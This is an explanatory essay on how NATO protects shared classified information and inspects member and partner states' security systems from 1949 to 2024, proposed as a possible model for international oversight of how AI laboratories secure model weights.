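# NATO security inspections of member states, and their use as a model for checking national oversight of AI laboratories

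## Who protects NATO's classified information

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 European and North American states. To plan a common defence, its members share information they would otherwise keep to themselves, such as war plans, intelligence assessments or the weak points of a radar. NATO classified information is information marked as classified that NATO originates or that members supply to it. Copies are kept in national ministries, military headquarters and private firms across the alliance, and in NATO's own buildings. Each member protects the copies on its territory under its own laws and to a common minimum standard. The NATO Office of Security (NOS), part of NATO's staff, periodically inspects the members' systems for protecting them.

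NATO does not publish its inspection reports. Outsiders know the arrangement from its published rules, declassified records and sources such as NATO's job advertisements, which describe what a post is for but not how well anyone does the work.

A secret shared among 32 states is less safe than it would be with the weakest of them alone, because each additional holder adds risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the 32 has a 1% chance per year of losing a given document, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them loses it is then 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. If one holder's chance rises to 10%, the total rises to about 34%. NATO's rules aim to reduce the risk both by limiting how many holders receive a document and by bringing careless holders up to the level of the rest.

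The second aim is harder because an ally usually cannot see how the others protect its secrets. Some pairs of allies visit one another under bilateral agreements, but each of the 32 allies examining all the others would require 992 examinations, while a common office needs only 32. A report on a country's security weaknesses would also be useful to any foreign intelligence service, including friendly ones, so a government has good reason to prefer that an international official write it rather than another ally.

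### Levels, clearances and control

NATO sorts its classified information into four levels, according to the harm that unauthorised disclosure would do.

| Level | Expected effect of unauthorised disclosure |
|---|---|
| COSMIC TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave damage to NATO |
| NATO SECRET | Grave damage to NATO |
| NATO CONFIDENTIAL | Damage to NATO |
| NATO RESTRICTED | Detriment to NATO's interests or effectiveness |

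A document's classification level determines how people must store, send and account for it. Offices called registries do the accounting. They receive, record and distribute classified documents, and can later show who had which copy.

Under the need-to-know rule, people may see classified NATO information only if their duties require it, whatever their rank or clearance. From NATO CONFIDENTIAL upwards, they also need a personnel clearance, which is a government's finding, after vetting, that it can trust them with information up to a stated level. For classified work at the same levels, a company needs a facility clearance, which is a government's finding that the firm, its staff and its premises can protect the information.

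In all of this NATO depends on national vetting, even inside its own headquarters. NATO's *Senior Agent* vacancy notice, which had a deadline of August 2026, sought a guard for the Brussels site, armed when necessary. The post requires a NATO SECRET clearance, which the successful candidate's own national authorities provide. A vetting mistake by one member state can therefore place an unsuitable guard at NATO headquarters.

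The last basic rule is originator control, which lets whoever created or supplied the information decide how others may use it and who they may release it to. A state that receives an ally's document may not hand it to an outside government, or lower its marking, without the originator's agreement. But the rule gives the originator no way to find out whether a recipient has left the document in an unlocked drawer, a gap that inspections are supposed to fill.

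### From the national authorities to the Council

Each member state must establish a national security authority, which is responsible for NATO classified information held by civilian and military bodies in that country. A designated security authority applies NATO security policy to industry, which in practice means dealing with firms and their facility clearances. In some states the national security authority does this itself.

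The national authorities meet in the Security Committee, which advises the North Atlantic Council on security policy. According to NATO's *Security Committee*, a web page last updated in October 2022, the committee reviews the policy and recommends changes to it. It also approves the more detailed directives on personnel, physical security, information handling, industry, and communication and information systems. Any member country, the Secretary General and NATO's senior military bodies can refer security matters to the committee. Its principals meet at least twice a year, and specialists in policy and in computer security meet separately as needed. The director of the NOS chairs the committee, which reports to the Council at least once a year.

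Unusually, the national authorities that the NATO Office of Security (NOS) inspects also approve the detailed rules it inspects them against, at meetings chaired by the chief inspector. This probably makes findings easier to accept, because an authority can hardly dismiss a standard that it helped to write. But each authority also expects to be inspected, which gives it some reason to be lenient about the failings of others. Outsiders cannot measure how lenient the authorities are.

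The NOS belongs to NATO's International Staff, which consists of some 1,000 civilians from member countries. NATO recruits some directly and borrows others from their governments, but all owe their allegiance to the organisation for the period of their appointment, according to NATO's *International Staff* page (2024). As of March 2026, the staff had six divisions headed by assistant secretaries general, according to NATO's *International Staff officials* page. The NOS is the security side of one of these, the Joint Intelligence and Security Division, which also has an intelligence side. The director of the NOS is also the division's deputy head for security.

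Besides carrying out inspections, the office guards the headquarters, looks after staff on missions abroad, protects the Secretary General, and has a branch for security intelligence. The Security and Policy Oversight Branch does the inspecting. According to an undated NATO vacancy notice for an administrative post there, the branch develops security policy and directives, helps others carry them out, and then audits whether they have done so. A larger organisation might separate those jobs, since an auditor who concludes that a rule is bad has to tell the colleagues who drafted it. But the people who drafted a rule know what it was for, and an office with limited staff may not have much choice.

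The same job notice is some of the better public evidence that inspection is a standing programme and not a series of occasional visits. The holder of the post coordinates the inspections and surveys, keeps a database of their records, including the follow-up of corrective actions, and revises the report templates. NATO wanted someone with "mature judgement and political sensitivity", and would accept an official on loan from a member's administration for up to six years. The notice does not show how often the branch visits a given country or how many corrective actions are overdue.

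The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, decides by consensus, and its national representatives act on instructions from their capitals. According to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*, each country at the Council table or on a subordinate committee "retains complete sovereignty and responsibility for its own decisions". The Security Committee is one of these subordinate committees, so its members cannot outvote a government and then give orders to its national security authority. The NOS cannot give such orders either, because its inspectors only make recommendations.

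### One document in three countries

An invented case shows how responsibility moves between these bodies. Suppose that Norway's defence ministry writes a report on how well a new sonar detects submarines, and decides to share it within NATO. (Any three members would do for the example.)

The ministry judges that disclosure would do grave damage and marks the report NATO SECRET, which makes Norway the originator. Norway's national security authority is responsible for everything up to this point: the vetting of the people who drafted the report, the computers they wrote it on, and the registry that records the report and sends it out by an approved route.

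A registry in Lisbon receives a copy of the report, records it and passes it to the Portuguese defence ministry, where a few officials need it because they are buying equipment for ships. Portugal is now responsible for protecting the report. The ministry must lock it away and keep it from colleagues who do not need it, and Portugal's national security authority answers to the other members for whether the ministry does so. Norway still controls only further release. Norwegian officials have no key to the cabinet where the report is kept and are not part of the Portuguese team that checks it.

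Portugal then wants an Italian company to build part of the sonar. Norway's limits on the use of the report still bind the Portuguese ministry, so it first checks whether they allow a contractor to have the report and, if they do not, asks Norway for permission. The Portuguese authorities also ask Italy's designated security authority whether the company holds a facility clearance for NATO SECRET. If it does, Portugal and the company can sign a contract that spells out the company's security duties, and the report can go to Italy. The company's security officer takes charge of it there and shows it only to employees who have a clearance and a need to know.

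The company now answers to Italy's designated security authority for protecting the report, and Italy's national security authority answers to the rest of the alliance. The Portuguese ministry, as the customer, can complain or cancel, but it does not supervise the company's strongroom. If the company hires a subcontractor in a fourth country, the same process starts again there.

The Norwegian author has now trusted two foreign governments, one of which had no part in the original exchange. The NOS did not vet the Portuguese officials, clear the Italian company or carry the report. Norway relies on Italy's assurance that the company is fit to hold the document, and on the NOS's periodic examination of how Italy reaches such judgments. If that examination is superficial, Norway has only Italy's assurance.

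### Inspections and surveys

People easily confuse the NOS's examinations with the much more numerous ones that states carry out at home, and inconsistent terms add to the confusion. NATO's vacancy notices use "audits" in one paragraph and "inspections and surveys" in the next.

The national authority carries out routine inspections, and nobody from NATO needs to be present. In the invented case, Italian officials visit the sonar company, count the documents against the register, look at the alarms and check that the people with access hold clearances. They act under Italian law and can withdraw the company's facility clearance, in which case it would lose its classified contracts.

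An NOS inspection periodically examines the system that a member state or one of NATO's own bodies uses to protect NATO classified information. In a member state, inspectors chiefly examine whether the authority that oversees the ministries and firms finds weaknesses and gets people to correct them. They might visit the sonar company, but only as a sample, to check the authority's account of its own work. Checking an overseer in this way, with at most a sample of the sites beneath it, is a system-level review. A few inspectors can cover a country with hundreds of classified sites, but they can miss a bad site outside the sample, and are most likely to do so where the national authority has missed it too.

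A survey is an NOS examination of a state or organisation outside NATO. The NOS carries out the first survey to certify that the state or organisation can protect NATO classified information, and later ones to check that it still complies. Unlike members, partners also need administrative arrangements, which the NOS helps to negotiate and which set out in detail how a partner will handle the information it receives. NATO keeps records of these arrangements alongside its security agreements with partners.

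Inspectors may look at much the same cabinets and registers in applicant and member states, but NATO has more leverage over applicants because it can withhold what they want until the survey is satisfactory. A member already receives the information and sits on the committee that approves the rules. The NOS would therefore probably get quicker results from an applicant than from an ally with the same faults, at least until the applicant joins.

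The public descriptions leave unclear whether NATO inspects the security of members' computer systems. A vacancy notice for an officer who accredits NATO's own information systems lists cyber security audits in NATO bodies and surveys in entities outside NATO, but doesn't mention member states. That would be consistent with each member approving its own networks. But the notice for the administrative post lists communication and information systems, "including Cyber Security", among the fields in which the branch verifies compliance, and it includes members in the branch's remit. It is more likely that inspections do cover members' systems and that the accreditation officer has different duties.

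The design interests people concerned with artificial intelligence because governments may come to have the Norwegian author's problem with model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A government may want assurance that another state is protecting the weights held by its frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, but be unable to send its own officials into the laboratories to look.

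## 1949 to 1989: how inspections began and how the Council limited them

In December 1949, when NATO was eight months old, its Standing Group proposed a security system for the alliance. The Standing Group was a military body made up of France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its proposal came with a security agreement for all twelve members to sign, and the North Atlantic Council approved both on 6 January 1950.

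The members made the agreement "at a military level", according to NATO's *Security Documents, 1952-1958* (1994), a guide to old committee records by consultants advising on declassification. Each country's chief of staff signed it, except in Iceland, which had none. According to the text in NATO's *Proposed Revision of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization Security System* (1951), each country undertook to protect the others' classified information, to make every effort to keep the originator's classification, to use the information in production only for military purposes, and to pass it to no other nation without the originator's consent. A second paragraph protected each country's patent rights in inventions disclosed to its allies.

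The agreement relied entirely on its signatories' promises. It had no provision for checking whether they kept them and no penalty if they did not.

The rules that went with it needed revising almost at once. The Standing Group's Security Coordinating Committee, made up of only the same three countries, prepared new ones in the spring of 1951. It relied partly on "on-the-spot surveys" in some member countries and in NATO's central agencies. So officials from other allies were apparently already looking at how members handled NATO's papers before NATO had a permanent office to do this. The document does not name the countries or describe what the surveyors found.

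The revision, which NATO's records call D.C. 2/7, was mainly about a new marking, COSMIC. In 1951 COSMIC was a warning added to a document's classification if it dealt with strategic plans or a few other delicate subjects, so a paper could be COSMIC Secret or even COSMIC Restricted. Registries had to send out COSMIC papers in numbered copies, collect a receipt at each step, and count everything they held on 1 July each year. Registry officers also had to make frequent unannounced checks. An inspector could therefore test a COSMIC registry by picking a copy number and asking to see either the document or the certificate of its destruction. Ordinary NATO papers needed no such special accounting and were much harder to check this way, which helps explain why the first inspectors spent so much of their time on COSMIC.

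D.C. 2/7 also made the Security Coordinating Committee responsible for supervising security throughout NATO "at all levels" and for periodically examining how the system worked. The nine other members had no seat on the committee, although it could call on them for help. This arrangement might have lasted if NATO had not reorganised in May 1951. The proposal then went to the Council's deputies, and a working group argued over it on their behalf until March 1952. The revised rules came into force on 8 April 1952, and the working group then considered who should run the system.

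### Three allies examine one another

Meanwhile France, the United Kingdom and the United States were trying something bolder among themselves. On 4 June 1951 their Tripartite Security Working Group agreed a set of principles and standards (Tripartite Security Working Group, 1952). Three of its recommendations were that each government should accept the standards, tell the other two its views on them, and put them into practice as quickly and completely as possible. The other two were that representatives of the three governments should meet regularly to observe how each country was applying the standards, and should keep up the contacts made at those meetings to exchange information on security systems and problems.

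The governments accepted the standards in an exchange of notes. In the autumn of 1952 their delegations, drawn from foreign ministries, armed forces and security services, spent about a week in each capital.

| Capital | Dates in 1952 | What the visitors saw |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 27–31 October | The FBI's file system and laboratory; an office of the US Air Force's investigators; the Bendix and Glenn L. Martin plants in Maryland |
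| London | 12–18 November | The War Office registry; the air force station at Benson; the Gloster and Bristol aircraft factories |
| Paris | 21–28 November | The national police headquarters; the state research body ONERA; the Brétigny flight-test field; the state armaments body DEFA; the Hispano-Suiza factory |

Lectures took up much of the time. The FBI showed a film about a day at the FBI, and the Royal Air Force demonstrated the police dogs it used to guard areas too large to fence. At the British factories, company officials explained their security arrangements and then led a tour. Each host ran its own programme and presumably chose places it was content to show. But the visitors also saw real registries and production lines, and the 1952 round deliberately included civilian offices and factories that the first round had missed.

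Each government reported what it had done since June 1951. The American delegation listed nine measures. The most important was an executive order of September 1951 that set minimum standards for classifying, sending and handling official information. Other measures extended screening to seamen and dock workers and moved many background investigations from the FBI to the Civil Service Commission, which freed FBI agents to look for spies. Another allowed the government to remove an employee over a reasonable doubt about their loyalty, where it had previously needed reasonable grounds to believe the person disloyal.

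The British had begun to check everyone with access to material above RESTRICTED against the records of the Security Service (MI5), and were making these checks at a rate about a third higher than at the time of the group's first meeting. For the most vital posts they had introduced "positive vetting", in which the candidate filled in a questionnaire, officials took up references, and investigators made enquiries in a minority of cases. Previously, candidates had played no part in their clearance. The Ministry of Defence had also increased the number of firms receiving its circular on aerial photographs that might help an enemy choose targets, from about 400 to about 4,000.

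France had started with less developed security arrangements. In January 1952 it created a permanent inter-ministerial commission for security and ordered every ministry to appoint a security officer. Common rules followed for ministries in May and for private defence firms in September. A July decree extended the penal code's crimes against state security to cover acts against other NATO powers.

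The review does not explain all of these changes, although the governments presented them as the result of their agreement. Two of the American measures came before the group had agreed its standards. In August 1950 Congress passed the port-security law behind the screening of dock workers, and in April 1951 President Truman signed the order on loyalty. Governments also had other reasons to act. In March 1950 a London court convicted the physicist Klaus Fuchs of passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and in May 1951 the British diplomats Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean disappeared, ten days before the group's first report. Britain would probably have tightened its vetting even without visits from the French and Americans. Governments that have to report recent changes to their allies also tend to list everything they have done, including measures the review did not prompt.

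Better evidence would be a measure that a government had promised in the review and would not otherwise have taken. The wider British checks come closest. According to the Tripartite Security Working Group, the British government committed itself to these checks by accepting the 1951 report, and they greatly increased the number of people it vetted. The French delegation likewise described its new rules as in the spirit of the 1951 standards. To be confident even about these cases, one would need to know what the British and French governments had already been planning.

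### What the three thought of one another

For each country, the other two delegations wrote a commentary on how it was applying the standards. Because the delegations named particular weaknesses, their comments give a better idea of what an allied review could reveal than anything in NATO's own guide to its records.

The French and British thought that the Americans had too little control over dealings with the press and too few restricted areas in buildings open to the public. They doubted that the Department of Defense's security agencies all applied the same policies, and suggested having a single agency. They also thought American staff screening covered so much that important matters might get too little attention. The British added a long complaint about a new immigration law, whose visa rules for foreign seamen they expected to slow down shipping. They argued that the new identity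 documents would be a security risk because they would be more valuable to thieves, but admitted to economic worries as well.

The French and American visitors wrote that nobody in Britain centrally reviewed the ministries' separate regulations, so there was no assurance of common standards. They also thought officials relied too heavily on checking names against the Security Service's files. They wanted more modern protective equipment, and positive vetting for everyone with access to TOP SECRET information except well-known officials. They liked what they saw in the factories, where firms seemed to follow official advice given in person, but noted a lack of written directives.

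The British and Americans credited the French with considerable progress in most fields. Their main reservation was that the new programme had not yet been carried out in the civil ministries. French agencies had also collected important information on subversion but had not pooled it properly, and the government had no legal basis for keeping Communists out of posts with access to classified material. Fixing that last problem required a change in French law, which the visitors understood to be on the way.

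The Americans, who ran background investigations on a large scale, told the British to do more of them, while the British, who reserved them for a few posts, told the Americans that they were spreading their efforts too thinly. The delegations knew the danger of transplanting features of one's own system into someone else's, and had warned against it in their introduction. At least one side must have been partly wrong about how much screening was enough, but we cannot tell which from the report, because nobody had measured how many unsuitable people either method caught.

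Each delegation agreed to re-examine the criticisms of its country. By the next meeting, which the group wanted to hold by October 1953, it was supposed to show either that a criticism was unfounded or that its government had acted on it. No one could compel a government to do either. Governments probably tolerated the arrangement because each country was both reviewer and reviewed, and because the results stayed secret. The report was marked CONFIDENTIAL, and the US National Security Agency released its copy only in 2014.

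The three delegations also wanted their governments to explore whether the rest of NATO would accept the same standards. Using the same method across NATO would have been awkward, because the alliance had fourteen members by the end of 1952 and each would have received thirteen sets of visitors.

### A bureau for the whole alliance

By then, NATO's working group had settled on a different arrangement. Its plan of July 1952, C-M(52)57, called for a Security Committee on which every member would sit, and a Security Bureau under the committee's authority. The Bureau would make sure that members and NATO bodies carried out NATO's security decisions, periodically examine the security system in national and international civil agencies, and report the results to the committee. The Standing Group would remain responsible for security in NATO's military organisation.

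NATO's guide does not record any objection by smaller members to supervision by the big three. But some of them probably minded it, because the first principle the working group agreed on was a committee that included every member.

The Security Committee first met on 10 March 1953. The Bureau's first head, J. Brunet, took up his post the following month. He was an assistant commissioner of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police with long experience of security work, and his country had no seat on the Standing Group. The committee had intended to elect a chairman from its members, and a Dutch representative chaired the first meeting. It then agreed that Brunet should take over, so the chief inspector presided over the authorities he inspected.

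On 10 June 1953 the Council rewrote the Bureau's terms of reference. It made clear that the Bureau belonged to NATO's international secretariat and that its staff should have both civilian and military experience. It also narrowed what the Bureau could inspect. In international civil agencies the Bureau would examine both the COSMIC system and the system for ordinary NATO papers, but in national civil agencies only the COSMIC system. In a member's foreign ministry, for example, the Bureau could inspect the COSMIC registry but not the storage of ordinary NATO SECRET papers.

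The Bureau depended on what governments told it for much else. In July 1953 the Security Committee discussed leaks to the press, the transport of documents, and how members enforced security during defence contracts. It asked the national delegations to take action or send in reports, which Brunet summarised. This took little effort and gave no offence, but it was a poor way to find problems that a government had not noticed or wanted to hide.

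NATO could perhaps demand more of a country that had not yet joined. In October 1954 the allies were negotiating West Germany's entry and needed to give its delegates classified papers. The head of the German delegation promised in writing to follow a provisional procedure. The Secretary General then noted that the Security Committee should later consider the longer-term problem, including whether an inspection of German security arrangements was desirable. The guide does not record whether one took place.

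### The decision of 2 March 1955

The allies had a strong incentive to revise the rules again. The United States was offering them an agreement on sharing information about the military uses of atomic energy, but would not put it into effect until the Council approved stricter security regulations. The Security Committee met for five days in January 1955 to go through the regulations, and was told to hurry so that the agreement could take effect.

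On 2 March 1955 the Council adopted the new regulations, which NATO issued as C-M(55)15(Final), and then the resolution on the atomic agreement. While adopting the regulations, it also agreed that one paragraph of the security procedures did not imply that the Security Bureau had "executive or other authority within national systems".

NATO's guide does not quote the paragraph or name the government that asked for the clarification. That government had presumably read the paragraph as giving the Bureau more power than it wanted the Bureau to have. Executive authority would have meant, for example, the power to order a ministry to replace a safe or withdraw an official's clearance. The words "or other" are broader, and a cautious government could read them as excluding even a right to enter.

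The Bureau went on carrying out inspections after the decision, but its inspectors could enter a ministry only with the government's permission, and only the government could act on what they found. The modern NOS works under similar limits. The members insisted on limiting the Bureau even as they were about to receive some of the most closely guarded information the Americans had. They were willing to accept stricter rules to get it, but not an outside official with power to enforce those rules in their own ministries.

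That day the Council also allowed holders of COSMIC papers graded Secret, Confidential or Restricted to replace the word COSMIC with NATO. COSMIC then remained only on top secret papers, which is why NATO's highest level is still called COSMIC TOP SECRET. If the 1953 terms still applied unchanged, this limited the Bureau's oversight of national civil agencies to their top secret papers.

### Stewart's division of labour

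Brunet's successor, D.L. Stewart, had fifteen member countries to cover as well as NATO's own civil agencies. In October 1956 he proposed a different programme, in which national security authorities would inspect the secondary registries in their countries and report the results to the Bureau. The Bureau would visit each country about once every two years to inspect the main registries and build personal links with the national authorities, which Stewart considered highly valuable. The Security Committee accepted the plan immediately.

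Stewart's plan suited the members because it left most of the inspecting to national authorities and did not ask governments to admit foreigners to every office that held a NATO document. It also suited the Bureau, which could not have inspected all those offices anyway.

The committee filled in the details over the next two years.

| What needed checking | Who inspected it | How often |
|---|---|---|
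| A member's central COSMIC registry | The Security Bureau | About every two years |
| The same registry, between the Bureau's visits | The national security authority | In the year between |
| COSMIC sub-registries | The national security authority | Every year |
| The main civil sub-registry, where the central registry was military | The Security Bureau | In place of the central registry |
| Factories and other non-government sites holding NATO classified information | The Security Bureau, after asking the government to arrange a visit | No fixed interval |

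The rule on factories dates from July 1958, after the United States raised the question of security in joint arms production and scientific cooperation. In keeping with the Council's 1955 position, the rule let the Bureau ask a member to arrange a factory visit but gave it no right to enter. The Bureau drew up a list of points to examine on these visits, which the committee approved unchanged in October.

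Dividing responsibilities between the civilian and military sides was also difficult. Central registries often held papers for both, and the Standing Group had its own security committee. After the two sides met in June 1958, the Security Committee accepted a note dividing the work between them, but recognised that the American central registry did not fit because it was in the Department of Defense and run entirely by military personnel. The United States supplied many of NATO's most sensitive secrets, yet its main registry was an exception to the general policy. The guide does not record who inspected it.

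Stewart's plan resembles a system-level review, but without a sample of sites to test a national authority's reports. Under the arrangements of 1957 and 1958, the Bureau's regular visits were to the main registry, and it had a stated duty to visit a sub-registry only where the main one was military. A national authority could therefore report every year that its sub-registries were in good order, and the Bureau might never visit one. Stewart may well have looked into some of them informally while cultivating his links, but the published programme did not require it.

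Not all members supplied information readily, either. When the committee studied how to destroy documents in an emergency, seven of the fifteen members described their procedures and test results. Nine answered a November 1957 questionnaire on the growing amount of classified paper. Some of the others may have had nothing useful to add, but an inspectorate that relies on national reports needs them from more than half of the members.

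NATO had more control over the opening of new registries than over existing ones, which no one could order a government to improve. In May 1958 France asked the Security Committee to approve a COSMIC registry in its embassy in Moscow. The committee thought it undesirable to send any NATO documents behind the Iron Curtain. France reduced its request to papers classified NATO SECRET and lower, but the committee still could not agree. It asked members what they were already sending to their embassies in the Soviet bloc, and did not have a report ready for the Council until February 1959.

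The guide does not report what the inspectors found. It describes the Security Committee's 24 meetings and 289 documents from these years, and records programmes, questionnaires and checklists, but not whether any registry failed an inspection, lost a document or improved by the next visit. The committee's files may well contain these findings, since the 1956 plan required national authorities to send in their results. In 1994 the consultants recommended that NATO release all of the committee's documents from the period.

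### Inspection in the later rules

By 1958 the members had amended C-M(55)15(Final) so often that the Security Bureau had to issue a complete new text. NATO kept that text in force for decades by sending out replacement pages for holders to put in their binders. Two sets of these pages, from 1974 and 1980, show how the rules on inspection had developed. By 1974 the Bureau had become the NATO Office of Security.

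The clearest statement about NOS visits concerns NATO's own bodies. It appears in pages of NATO's *Security Within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* revised in October 1974, which cover the agencies through which groups of members jointly bought and maintained equipment. These agencies could pass classified information to certain outside organisations made up of NATO members. They had to record everything they passed on, and the NOS would examine these records during its "annual inspections". The NOS could also inspect the outside organisation itself, which might then have to reconfirm in writing that it was following NATO's rules.

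The rules required each member to set up its own internal controls, including periodic inspections, to keep track of NATO SECRET documents moving within the country. They set no frequency for these inspections and did not require members to send the results to Brussels.

A new section on computers shows the same difference in treatment. Everyone with a computer that handled NATO classified information had to check its security features as often as possible, but NATO's commands and agencies had to do so at least once a year. Every year they also had to search their computer rooms for hidden listening devices and test whether the equipment gave off radiation that an eavesdropper could pick up. Elsewhere, the responsible security authority set the intervals. The technical danger was the same in a NATO headquarters as in a national ministry, so the most likely explanation is that NATO could set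 a timetable for its own staff more easily than for a government.

The 1980 revision kept national authorities in a strong position. In *Security Within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, acting Secretary General Petrignani (1980) presented the Council with amendments that the Security Committee had agreed in March, and said he would assume the Council's approval unless someone objected by 5 September. One amendment covered staff at NATO commands and agencies who wanted to travel to countries that NATO regarded as a security risk. The head of the command or agency could refuse permission for any reason, but could not grant it if the traveller's national security authority had advised against the trip.

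The pages issued afterwards in NATO's *Security Within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1980) relied on the same authorities for physical security. Those authorities certified strong rooms and kept the lists of approved equipment, and a NATO command had to consult its host country before buying any. The pages also called for a technical inspection, at least once a year, of rooms that needed protection against eavesdropping. These inspections extended beyond NATO's own buildings, but they were searches for microphones and had little to do with how well a country supervised its ministries.

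Some of the language in these pages goes back to the three-power experiment. In 1952 the Tripartite Security Working Group wanted cleared people to have such "habits, associates and discretion as to cast no doubt upon their trustworthiness". NATO's rules used the same words in 1974 and 1980. The group also asked for closer scrutiny of people of "Russian or Satellite origin or connection". NATO's 1974 rules referred instead to connections with nationals of Communist countries, which in 1980, to meet the wishes of some members, became countries "with special security risks". Both bodies may have taken the wording from an older national regulation. But the three governments had planned to offer their standards to the rest of NATO, and the match makes it likely that they succeeded.

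Their way of checking those standards did not spread in the same form. NATO's rules do not mention allies writing commentaries on one another, and left the checking to each country and to the international office. It is uncertain how often the office visited members in the 1970s and 1980s. Replacement pages contain only the parts of a volume that changed, so a clause on visits could have stood elsewhere in it, untouched since the 1950s. The agreed interval of about two years is the last one on the public record before the Cold War ended.

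## 1990 to 2024: security surveys of candidate and partner states

After the Cold War, NATO began to share classified information with many more governments outside the alliance. In 1994 it set up the Partnership for Peace, a programme of military cooperation open to neutral states such as Sweden and to former members of the Warsaw Pact. Partners that sent troops on a NATO operation needed to see some of the plans for it, and several partners wanted to become full members. Some of the officials who would handle this information had begun their careers working with Moscow.

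NATO's founding members had shared secrets after only promising to protect them, but a candidate or partner government normally had to sign a security agreement and then pass an NOS survey before it received any. NOS surveyed these governments again afterwards.

### From the survey to the document

NATO's *Directive on the Security of Information* (2012) lists the steps between a survey and the release of a document. Suppose that in 2013 a NATO officer wanted to give Sweden, then a partner, part of a NATO SECRET paper by the Military Committee, the alliance's senior military body. The officer would write to the director of the International Military Staff, identifying the paper and explaining which part Sweden should have and why. The director's staff would check that the reason was adequate, that Sweden had a security agreement with NATO, and that the NOS had surveyed Sweden "with a positive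 result". They would then send the request to the committee with the power to release the paper. Each member's representative would have to get any approval required by their own government, and the committee could decide at a meeting or by letting a deadline pass without objection.

The committee also had to ensure that Sweden got only what it needed. The first page of Sweden's copy listed the committee, the date of the decision and any conditions. At least every six months, NATO's bodies reported such releases to the central registry in Brussels, and any member's authorities could ask the registry for details.

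A good survey therefore made a partner eligible to receive information, but someone in NATO still had to make a case for releasing each paper. For activities that the Council had approved, however, a committee could clear a whole series of papers in advance.

NATO could also share classified information without a survey. In exceptional circumstances, to meet an operational need, it could accept the recipient's own written assurance. Alternatively, a member state could act as sponsor, either by passing on the recipient's promise to protect NATO's information as strictly as it had agreed to protect the sponsor's, or by vouching for the recipient's security system. A commander who has to warn a partner's troops of an attack can hardly wait for inspectors, but these exceptions let NATO give classified information to a state that the NOS had never visited, on the word of a single ally or of the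 state itself.

A favourable survey can also go out of date when a state's relations with NATO change, even if its physical security and record-keeping do not. The sample markings in the 2012 directive include NATO/RUSSIA CONFIDENTIAL, for papers from the alliance's joint work with Russia. Two years later, Russia annexed Crimea. NATO could stop sending papers, but it could not undo the disclosure of those that Russian officials had already read.

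NATO has since changed the rules. In November 2020 the Security Committee approved a new version of the directive, and NATO (2020) told holders to destroy the old one. The wider security policy gained a separate part on outsiders, called Enclosure H. NATO also wrote a new directive for its own staff on dealing with outsiders and revised its guide for the outsiders themselves, according to NATO (2026), a text published by Ukraine's Security Service. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine lists this guide among the NATO documents it adopted word for word as national military standards in 2021, although Ukraine, as a partner, had no vote on the text.

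### What the candidates changed

The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined NATO in March 1999. The next month NATO published a Membership Action Plan that required later candidates to have "sufficient safeguards and procedures to ensure the security of the most sensitive information". Most needed new legislation to comply. By November 2002, at least eleven of twelve new or aspiring members in Central and Eastern Europe had a law on state secrets. Ten of the twelve had also passed a law giving the public access to official information.

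| Country | Joined NATO | Access-to-information law | State-secrets law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 1999 | 1992 | 1995, amended 1999 |
| Poland | 1999 | 2001 | 1999 |
| Slovakia | 2004 | 2000 | 2001 |
| Bulgaria | 2004 | 2000 | 2002 |
| Romania | 2004 | 2001 | 2002 |

Romania finished its secrecy law in a hurry. The Constitutional Court had struck down a first version on procedural grounds in April 2001. A year later, according to a Bucharest newspaper, a colonel in the Romanian Intelligence Service told a Senate committee he had received signals from Brussels that morning that Romania might face criticism if the bill did not pass before 16 April. He said he would agree to any version as long as the senators passed it quickly, and they approved the text the lower house had already adopted. NATO invited Romania to join in November 2002.

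Bulgaria also passed its law in April 2002. Its foreign minister had reportedly defended the bill by saying that NATO's experts considered it one of the best from the applicant countries. Members of parliament from several parties challenged the law in court in May, arguing that it violated the constitutional right to information. The State Commission on Information Security (ДКСИ in Bulgarian) is in charge of the new system. According to ДКСИ (2021), it organises, coordinates and controls the protection of classified information, and is responsible for meeting Bulgaria's treaty obligations in this field.

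Vetting affected people more directly. In Poland the ombudsman questioned whether the new clearance rules were constitutional, and judges objected to investigators searching their lifestyles for anything that might expose them to pressure. Slovakia's new security agency planned to examine officials' political and religious affiliations and extramarital affairs as possible grounds for blackmail. Romania reportedly intended to refuse clearances to security staff with anti-Western attitudes.

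Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024, and both had been partners since 1994. Under the 2012 directive, EU states outside NATO could receive NATO information through the EU only if they had a valid security agreement with the alliance, so both countries probably had years of practice in handling NATO papers. On joining, Finland became a party to the members' own security agreement, which dates in its present form from the late 1990s. The text in Law Insider's *Suomen säädöskokoelman*, a copy from Finland's treaty series, requires each party to have a national security authority, keep to common standards and vet the people with access. NATO has not published its surveys of either country, but both countries probably had much less to change than Romania did.

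### Did NATO spread secrecy?

Alasdair Roberts, who taught public administration at Syracuse University, argued at the time of the Romanian and Bulgarian laws that NATO was spreading a culture of secrecy left over from the early Cold War. American military planners led the drafting of NATO's security policy in the 1950s, when Washington was preoccupied with loyalty, and he thought the policy favoured secrecy far more than security required. The policy covered sensitive information throughout a government, whether or not it came from NATO. Its lowest level, RESTRICTED, protected material of negligible importance. Originator control also let a government that had supplied information block another government from disclosing it, whatever the second country's access law provided.

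Some of NATO's own members had made similar complaints while negotiating the 1955 regulations. Denmark objected to NATO setting rules for information that was not NATO's, and Italy foresaw constitutional difficulties. Norway wanted to abolish the RESTRICTED classification because it found the definition too vague, but withdrew the proposal for the sake of unity. Canada feared that the Security Bureau would gain an improper role in shaping national policy. It said so in a memorandum dated six days before the Council declared that the Bureau had no authority within national systems, so Canada may well be the government that asked for that declaration.

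Roberts particularly criticized NATO for keeping the policy from the public. It was unclassified, but in February 2002 the NOS refused to release it, saying that even unclassified NATO information was for official use only. NATO also told its members to withhold their copies. A Romanian senator who heard that Brussels wanted the bill passed by 16 April therefore had no good way to find out what NATO actually required, and neither did the groups campaigning against the bill. Roberts admitted that his own account of the policy was largely speculative for the same reason.

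One reply is that a government that chooses to receive another country's secrets must protect them to the owner's satisfaction. Canada's justice minister made this case to parliament in 2001, while defending tighter limits on the release of information from allies. She argued that the allies would stop supplying it without a guarantee of confidentiality. The argument is strong for papers that come from NATO. If Romania could publish a Norwegian report under Romanian access law, Norway would not send the next one, and Romanian readers would be no better informed.

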